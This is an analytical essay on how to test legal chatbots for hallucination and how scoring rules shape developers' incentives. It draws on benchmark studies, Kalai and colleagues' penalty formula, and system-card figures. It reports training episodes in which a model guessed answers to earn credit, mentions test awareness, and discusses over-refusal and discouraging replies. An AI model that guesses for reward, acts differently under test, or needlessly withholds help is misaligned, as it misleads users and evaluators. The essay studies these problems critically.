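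Suppose a manager in Dublin asks a chatbot, "When do the EU AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to our hiring software?" On 26 July 2026, the right answer was 2 August 2026. The next day, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that delayed the duties for judges' research tools, came into force. The National Law Review explains that the amendment's new date, 2 December 2027, also applies to systems used in employment. A model trained before the amendment and without a search tool could still answer 2 August 2026 after that had become wrong.

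The answer key can go out of date in the same way. A benchmark that included this question in June and never revised it would now reward models that hadn't learned of the amendment and penalize those that had. Knowing only that the EU had "postponed the AI Act" wouldn't be enough. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that national authorities still received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and that companies must still support their staff's AI literacy.

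Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. They also measured what happens when a model reads the wrong version. In one of their 1,670 cases, a woman claimed a payment from the social security fund after her sister died. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law at the time did not include siblings. The law has included them since 2015, so a model that reads the current text can cite the right section and still give the wrong answer for this case.

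The researchers gave 13 open-weight models either the text in force at the time of the decision or the current text. Reading the current text lowered the models' average score by 0.45 points out of 10 where an amendment had changed the rule, but not where it had changed only the wording. Even where the rule had changed, the score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that checks only section numbers would therefore miss most of the decline.

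They also looked at 53 legal benchmarks and concluded that none grades whether a model used the right version of the law. That seems slightly overstated, because one of the 53, *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), does include this in its scoring. Its 312 questions concern amended German laws. An AI model drafted 697 questions, and two senior law students and a lawyer rejected more than half, often because the amendment did not change the answer.

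In one question, a tenant objects by email to an eviction notice in February 2025, and the landlord replies that the objection needs a handwritten signature. The landlord would have been right before 1 January 2025, but an email has been enough since then. In other questions the old law applies, such as one where a police officer orders a blood test without a judge's approval in March 2017, five months before a new law allowed it.

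Prior and colleagues compared models that worked from memory, models that searched the web, and models that received only the versions of the law in force on the date in the question. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome. The last column covers two methods of finding the right provisions.

| Model | Law needed | Memory | Web search | Dated versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
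| GPT-5.1 | New | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| GPT-5.2 | Old | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Even these figures overstate how well the models did from memory, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and a guess is often right. GPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome in 40% of its answers from memory, but none of those answers had fully correct reasoning, and it never declined to answer.

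Web search helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. It can find a rule that changed after training, but it tends to favour recent law. With web search, the models scored about 0.2 points higher (out of 1) on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones. The other methods showed no clear gap. A tenant whose landlord served a notice in April 2026 may need England's old rules, but a search could easily return only the new ones.

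The dated versions worked best, but the system's task was easier than a public chatbot's would be, because every question contained a date and the collection covered only six German statutes. The models are also fairly old. A current model with search would probably do better, though it would still need to work out which date matters.

### The right place and the right person

A rule can be real, current and on the right subject and still not apply. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Thirty days is the usual limit in a civil case, and a chatbot could correctly cite the rule that sets it. But the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking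 whether the cited rule exists or is relevant would not catch the error.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose recording the place, date, type of court and stage of the case for every test question, then judging each important claim against those details. They tried this on 18 answers they had written themselves, so the test shows how the method works but not how often real chatbots fail.

Users often leave out these details. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) finds that the language of a question influences which country's rules a chatbot assumes. If the tenant in Leeds asked in Polish, the chatbot might answer with Polish law. A fair test would therefore include questions that don't mention a place, and count asking for the place as a correct response.

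When it is clear which place a question is about, it can be easy to mark an answer wrong, but it is harder to explain the error. *Right Number, Wrong State?* tested two models on three Medicaid income limits in each US state and Washington, DC. On 47 of the 153 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly gave a wrong figure that matched another state's limit, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 37. But some of those figures were the state's own limits from earlier years or under a different reporting convention. One answer for Oklahoma, 41% of the poverty level, matched Iowa's current limit but also Oklahoma's limit in 2018. Excluding such cases left 25 wrong-state answers for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

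The cause may not matter for a pass-fail test, since 41% is wrong for Oklahoma today either way. But the developer needs to know the cause to fix the error, because outdated figures call for newer data, while confusion between states calls for better matching of figures to places.

### When lawyers disagree

Researchers measure agreement between markers with coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement is high when the markers have an official answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two raters had both the official answer and the relevant documents, and their kappa was 0.88. Prior and colleagues compared an AI judge with a legal expert and found a kappa of 0.86 on whether the outcome was right, but only 0.55 on whether the answer relied on the right provisions. For *JUDGEBERT*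 (2025), annotators judged whether a simplified legal text kept the meaning of the original, and their alpha was 0.10.

The coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and the people differed, but they suggest that "Is the deadline four months?" is a much safer test question than "Is this a fair account of the law?"

A high percentage of agreement between graders can hide disagreement about which answers failed. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. The paper attributes this to the steps nearly always being present. A release test would have the same problem if errors were rare. For example, if two lawyers each marked 100 answers and each failed two, with no overlap, they would agree on 96% of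 the answers despite disagreeing about every failure.

Researchers can reduce disagreement among reviewers by asking them narrower questions. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) found that reviewers' agreement on correctness improved by 11% when they marked each legal point separately instead of giving a whole answer one score. *CrossLex* (2026), which compares models across several countries' laws, leaves out contested law by using only questions with one legally defensible answer. That makes the scores more reliable, but they don't measure how a model handles a real dispute.

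Taranukhin and Shwartz would keep such questions and label them "unsettled". Suppose two courts have disagreed about whether a landlord can serve a notice by text message. The right answer is that the law is unclear, and a chatbot that confidently picks one side should lose marks even if a higher court later agrees with it. Lawyers may find it easier to agree that a dispute exists than on who is right, though some will disagree about whether there is a dispute.

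### Which errors could decide a release?

A pass-fail test needs errors that a second marker would almost always confirm. Only some legal errors meet that standard:

| Error | Best use | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statute | Pass-fail | A nearly complete database, and a person to check each rejected citation |
| Invented case | Pass-fail where records are good | The same, with more checking |
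| Altered quotation | Pass-fail | The version of the text for the relevant date |
| Outdated deadline or amount | Pass-fail | A short list of rules that lawyers confirm on the day of the test |
| Wrong country or state | Pass-fail if the question names the place | A separate answer for each place |
| Misrepresented authority | Reported estimate | Lawyers to read a sample, and a published rate of disagreement |
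| Real rule that doesn't fit the facts | Reported estimate | Full facts and expert marking |
| One-sided answer on contested law | Reported estimate | Agreement that the law is unsettled |

A blatant misrepresentation, such as reporting that a court allowed an appeal it had dismissed, could also go in the pass-fail test. Most cases are less clear, and a developer shouldn't block a release over a difference of half a percentage point when two lawyers would mark the same answers differently.

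The test for outdated rules would be the most useful to tenants and benefit claimants, and it needn't be huge. If a model answered 300 randomly chosen questions about current deadlines and amounts without a serious error, the developer could be about 95% confident that the model's rate of serious errors on such questions was below 1%. The developer would have to update the questions and repeat the test after release, using the same search tools that its customers have, because a model that passed on the AI Act's dates in June 2026 would have failed by August.

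## What laboratories would optimize under one score or two

Once a developer holds back a release because of a test result, or advertises a good result, its staff have a reason to raise the score. The easiest way to raise it may not help the tenant in Leeds. Staff could teach the chatbot more housing law, but they could also train it to guess more often or to stop answering questions about eviction. The scoring rule determines which of these changes raises the score.

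### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because the usual tests reward it. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Their account begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They prove that a model will usually make some errors after this stage even if the text contains none. The proof imagines a sorting test, in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. The share that the model would sort wrongly then sets a minimum for how often it produces errors of its own:

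*error rate ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − calibration gap*

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small after pretraining. The middle term is also small for many facts, since a person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones.

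The remaining errors are sorting errors, which are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a newly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reference number of an obscure judgment is a similar kind of fact.

A finished chatbot could still avoid inventing things, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue from a different proof that every model must hallucinate on some questions. But their proof counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know".

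After pretraining, developers could train models to say "I don't know" when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues think the tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. Suppose a model puts the chance that the tenant's notice period is four months at 40%, two months at 35% and six months at 25%. Answering "four months" scores 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right averages 0.01 points, so a model gets the highest expected score by never admitting doubt.

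A search tool doesn't remove the incentive. When the search fails to settle the question, the grading still favours a guess.

### Setting a price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the test question itself, how confident it needs to be before it answers. They call this threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses points according to this formula:

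*penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)*

The formula makes *t* the break-even point. If the model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, then:

*expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)*

This is above zero when *p* × (1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model therefore gains by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and loses by answering when it is below.

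| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for the 40% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The paper prints the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 0.75 ÷ 0.25, which is 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above 67%. A test that used the printed figure would therefore reward models for guessing when they were between 67% and 75% sure, even though its instructions were to answer only when at least 75% sure.

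Some exams for people have also taken marks off for wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT and some of India's national entrance exams.

For legal questions, the threshold could in principle come from the stakes. If a right answer about a filing deadline is worth £500 to the average claimant and a wrong one costs £4,500, the penalty should be 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%. Kalai and colleagues agree that an ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as it is stated in the test. One model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting its caution. If the threshold isn't stated, developers have to guess how cautious the model should be, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another.

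### Three models and 100 legal questions

Three new hypothetical models, A, B and C, answer the same 100 questions about housing law and benefits:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score at a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70 − (3 × 20) = 10 |
| B | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 − (3 × 3) = 48 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An accuracy metric ranks model A first, B second, and C third. Counting only errors reverses the order, so C ranks as the safest because it never answers. With the penalty, B ranks first, A second, and C last, because a model that never answers is useless.

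Models A and B might know the same amount of law. Suppose both answer the same 60 questions and get 57 right. A also answers 30 questions that B declines, and gets 13 (43%) of them right. A therefore outscores B only if the threshold is below 43%. At a 90% threshold, A would score −110 and B would score 30.

A developer could therefore move from B to A, or back, without teaching its model any law. Encouraging the model to guess would raise its accuracy score by 13 points. If the errors could lead to someone losing a home, it would also create 17 new hazards for every 100 questions.

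### Why one extra test may not change much

Kalai and colleagues think that adding a special test for hallucination would fail if the ordinary tests stayed the same, because the ordinary tests would outnumber it. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the ten also used language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

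Suppose a developer judges its models by their average on ten tests of 100 questions each. Nine use right-or-wrong grading and one deducts three points for each wrong answer. On every test there are 20 questions where the model has only a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses on all of them, it gains six points on each ordinary test and loses 36 points on the special one:

*(9 × 6 − 36) ÷ 10 = +1.8 points*

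Guessing still raises the average score, even though the special test penalizes it heavily. Kalai and colleagues contrast guessing with a harmless habit, such as starting too many replies with "Certainly". A developer can correct that habit with one test because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other benchmarks, whereas a model that stops guessing loses points on almost all of them.

The calculation assumes that the developer gives every test equal weight. If a bad result on the hallucination test could block a release, the developer would care about it far more than its one-tenth share of the average suggests. The paper's argument therefore applies better to leaderboard tests than to tests that can block a release.

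If legal errors are moved from the safety score to a separate accuracy metric that uses right-or-wrong grading, Model A will beat Model B on that metric, and the developer will still have a reason to train its model to guess. Separating the scores prevents legal knowledge from hiding other dangers, but it doesn't by itself make legal answers more cautious.

Kalai and colleagues support their claim with mathematics and a survey of benchmarks. They predict that models would become more careful if developers changed the grading, but they don't report an experiment that shows this. They also accept that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A wrong page number and a wrong appeal deadline would lose the same number of points, and a reply such as "probably four months, but check" doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups.

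### How a merged score can hide a loss

Suppose a developer's safety score is the average of how often a model resists requests for dangerous help and how often it answers legal questions correctly.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to dangerous requests | 95 | 92 |
| Legal accuracy | 60 | 90 |
| Merged score | 77.5 | 91 |

The merged score rises by 13.5 points. Yet the new model helps with eight out of every 100 dangerous requests instead of five, an increase of 60%. A reader who saw only the merged score would think the developer had made the model much safer.

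Changing the weights helps only a little. Legal accuracy rose by 30 points and resistance fell by three, so the merged score would fall only if resistance made up more than 91% of it. With weights that lopsided, the score would measure little besides resistance. Reporting only the lower of the two results would also hide the drop in this case, because the lower result rises from 60 to 90.

Something similar happens with real results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, compares the model with Claude Mythos 5 on general knowledge and on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. Averaging the two gives Mythos 5 a clear lead:

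| | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| MASK prompts without a lie | 96.9% | 91.4% |
| Average | 71.9% | 82.4% |

Mythos 5 would score higher than Sonnet 5 if their knowledge and honesty results were averaged, even though it lied in 8.6% of the MASK prompts and Sonnet 5 in only 3.1%. Anthropic instead reports the two results separately, so readers can see that the more knowledgeable model was less honest under pressure.

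### What Claude's results add

Anthropic's knowledge figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test covering 41 subjects that models answer from memory. It records right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, though it isn't a legal benchmark. The main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers, which is the same as the penalty formula at a 50% threshold. Anthropic gives some of the figures below, and the others follow by subtraction. The last column applies the harsher penalty for a 75% threshold.

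| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Right minus wrong | Score at a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 73.4% | 20.9% | 5.7% | 53 | 11 |
| Opus 4.8 | about 58% | 21.2% | about 21% | 37 | about −5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 20 | −33 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 49% | 35.0% | about 16% | 14 | about −56 |

The two Sonnet models are a real example of the contrast between Models A and B. Sonnet 5 gave slightly fewer right answers than Sonnet 4.6 but far fewer wrong ones, because it withheld answers more often. It would therefore score slightly lower on accuracy alone but higher under the other scoring rules. Anthropic cautions that the results may partly reflect a fault in training, because its staff had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy.

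At the 75% threshold, only Mythos 5 does better than a model that never answers. That is a harsh way to judge the other three, since nobody had told them to answer only if they were 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold for this reason.

The choice of score can also change a model's rank greatly. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. The hallucination measure is how often a model answers wrongly when it could have said it didn't know. Anthropic's figures help explain the gap. Mythos 5 did not correctly answer 26.6% of the questions, and in nearly four-fifths of those cases it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. For Sonnet 5, which answered far fewer questions correctly, the share was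 half.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that the new model abstained even less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. At a 75% threshold it would fall further behind, because each wrong answer would lose it three points instead of one. Anthropic announced an upgrade to this model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

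These figures show that a new version of a model can abstain more and make fewer errors than the previous one, or abstain less and make more errors, but they don't show that a scoring rule caused either change. Anthropic doesn't explain why its 5.1 model abstained less, and may not have intended it.

Anthropic staff who reviewed Sonnet 5's behaviour during training found more direct evidence. In one episode, a user asked for the total price of three water heaters and wanted only a dollar figure in reply. The model could not look up the prices. In its private reasoning it described its estimates as "pure speculation without actual data access", then answered $8,400. In another episode, it reasoned that the rigorous answer to a maths problem was likely huge but that the problem's setter probably wanted a small one, and it called 300 the "SAFEST bet".

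The second case fits the theory well, since the model chose its answer by thinking about what would earn credit. The user partly caused the first, because the instruction didn't allow the model to express doubt. A legal test that accepted only "two months", "four months" or "six months" would have the same effect. Neither case involved law. Reviewers chose both as examples of worrying behaviour, so they can't show how often models guess to earn credit.

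### The cost of withholding answers

A score that penalised errors but not refusals would favour Model C. No developer could sell a chatbot that refused everything, but a developer could make its chatbot refuse more often, especially on subjects that bring in little money, such as questions from tenants facing eviction.

There is already some evidence of a trade-off between caution and usefulness. In tests of requests about cyberattacks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters a wide safety margin and expects them to block some harmless requests. But the trade-off isn't fixed, since those filters blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

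The evidence for law is thinner. Innovating for the Public Good recorded how often AI platforms left voting questions unanswered, especially in Spanish, but did not study what voters do after a refusal. The harm from refusals is therefore a prediction, though a plausible one. A self-represented litigant who gets no answer may file nothing or file the wrong thing, whereas a solicitor can open a textbook.

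The penalty formula gives "I don't know" a score of zero, as if it left the user no worse off. To include the harm from being turned away, a test could subtract a cost *c* for each withheld answer. With *k* as the penalty for a wrong answer, answering is then worthwhile when:

*p > (k − c) ÷ (1 + k)*

If a tenant can easily phone a housing adviser, *c* might be close to zero, and a penalty of 3 then gives the usual threshold of 75%. If the tenant's hearing is tomorrow morning, being turned away might do as much harm as a right answer would do good, so *c* would be 1 and the threshold would fall to 50%.

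That seems to favour bolder answers for people without lawyers, but they are also less able to catch a mistake. If a wrong answer did them three times as much harm, *k* would be 9 and the threshold would be 80% even with *c* at 1. Having no lawyer makes both refusals and errors more harmful, and without research on what people do after either one, it's hard to know which effect is larger.

Penalizing refusals puts Model C far behind the other two. With *k* at 3 and *c* at 1, Model A scores 0, Model B scores 8 and Model C scores −100. Model B stays ahead of Model A until the penalty for a refusal exceeds 1.27 points, so even a fairly heavy penalty leaves the model that guesses behind.

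A chatbot can also fail to help without refusing. Anthropic measures what it calls "wet blanket" behaviour, meaning replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Sonnet 5 was slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on this measure, although the two models refused legitimate requests at about the same rate. A tenant who is told "Disputes with landlords rarely go well, and you should think hard before challenging this notice" might give up a good defence, but the reply would not count as a refusal.

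Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 5's discouraging replies may be linked to its lower sycophancy, since a model that flatters people less may also discourage them more. Mythos 5.1 fits that explanation. Anthropic found it less sycophantic overall than earlier models but more discouraging than Mythos 5, even though it withheld fewer answers. Discouraging replies therefore became more common both in Sonnet 5, which abstained more than its predecessor, and in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less. This pattern suggests that pressure to make fewer factual errors is not the cause. A developer would need to measure tone separately from both errors and refusals.

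### Four ways to build the score

Developers and regulators could combine these measurements in at least four ways. The effects in this table are mostly predictions based on incentives rather than observations of a legal safety score in use.

| Design | What it rewards | The easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged average | Whichever component is cheapest to improve | Use gains in legal knowledge to offset losses elsewhere |
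| Separate scores | Whichever score customers and journalists notice | Advertise the good result and bury the bad one |
| Separate minimum standards | Reaching every minimum, but nothing beyond it | Test many versions until one passes |
| Penalties inside ordinary tests | Answering only when sufficiently confident | Be cautious only when the test asks for it |

A merged average of legal accuracy and resistance to dangerous requests is the easiest design to publish and the easiest to misread. It gives developers a reason to care about legal errors, which supporters of the harm argument want. But a developer that can raise legal accuracy by ten points with a larger model, or resistance to dangerous requests by one point with months of safety work, will probably choose the larger model. Even if every number was true, the higher average would be safetywashing, because it would present a gain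 in capability as progress on safety.

The weights in a merged score can also be hard to see. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores in its automated audit of Sonnet 5 depend on the mix of scenarios, and it uses them mainly to compare models. A merged legal safety score would likewise depend on its mix of questions. Adding 200 easy questions about famous laws would raise every model's score, and a developer could pick questions that suited its own model.

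In the hypothetical example, publishing each result separately would have exposed the fall from 95 to 92. Anthropic didn't average its results for Mythos 5.1, so readers can see that the model did better than its predecessor on most tests of ability but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

The weakness of separate scores is that nobody has to act on the worse one. Fable 5's developer could truthfully advertise it as first for factual accuracy and leave out that it ranks 15th for avoiding hallucination. Developers can also hide a bad score among many others in a long report. As the comparison of Models A and B shows, the accuracy score will still reward guesses unless someone changes how it treats them.

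Under **separate minimum standards**, a model must meet every standard before release, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Suppose the minimums were 94 for resistance to dangerous requests and 80 for legal accuracy. In the merged-score example, the old model would fail on law and the new one on dangerous requests, so the developer would have to fix the new model before releasing it.

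The legal standard needs two parts, because a model that refused every question would pass a limit on wrong answers alone. One version would allow at most five wrong answers in 100 and require at least 50 right ones. Model A would fail because it gave 20 wrong answers, Model C would fail because it gave no right ones, and Model B would pass.

Minimum standards give developers no reason to exceed them, and may let models get worse. A developer could replace a model that scored 98 for resistance with one that scored 94, without consequences. A second rule against releasing a model that is clearly worse than the one it replaces would prevent this, but it would also make developers reluctant to publish an unusually good result.

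Repeated testing is a more serious problem. A model that makes serious errors in 1% of its answers has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-question test of current deadlines and amounts by luck. If the developer tested ten versions of that model, each with fresh questions and independent results, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

To assess biological risk, Anthropic tests several versions of a model from different points in training and reports the highest score, because a higher score means more danger. A similar remedy for law would be to report the worst result among the versions tested. The developer should at least disclose every attempt.

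Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers within ordinary tests. The penalties would apply to tests of science and programming as well as law, so a model would have fewer chances to raise its score by guessing. This approach also handles Models A, B and C sensibly with a single number, but it doesn't measure resistance to dangerous requests, so a developer would still need other safety tests.

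A developer could game the score by training the model to be careful only when the prompt states a confidence threshold. The tenant won't write, "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident," so the model might still guess. A housing charity could put that instruction in its chatbot's system prompt, but most people use general products they haven't set up themselves.

Testers can check for this by asking the same legal questions at several thresholds and then with none. Kalai and colleagues call proper adjustment "behavioral calibration" and suggest comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. A calibrated model should withhold more answers when the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, and more than 90% of the answers it still gives should be right. The test with no threshold would show what an ordinary user gets.

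The model may be able to tell even that version from real use. In Anthropic's automated audit, Sonnet 5 wrote something that showed some awareness it might be in a test in about 6% of transcripts, mostly in extreme scenarios. Anthropic has found that this awareness has only modest effects on behaviour so far, and a plain question about notice periods is much harder to recognize as a test than a staged crime. Still, a benchmark that uses the wording of real tenants' questions would be safer than one that uses neat exam questions.

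A developer that adopts this design alone still puts itself at a disadvantage. If it trains a model to behave like B while the popular leaderboards keep right-or-wrong grading, the model will score 57 to a competitor's 70, and customers may conclude that it knows less law. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination a "socio-technical" problem. Someone has to write a better scoring rule, and the people who run the influential leaderboards have to use it.
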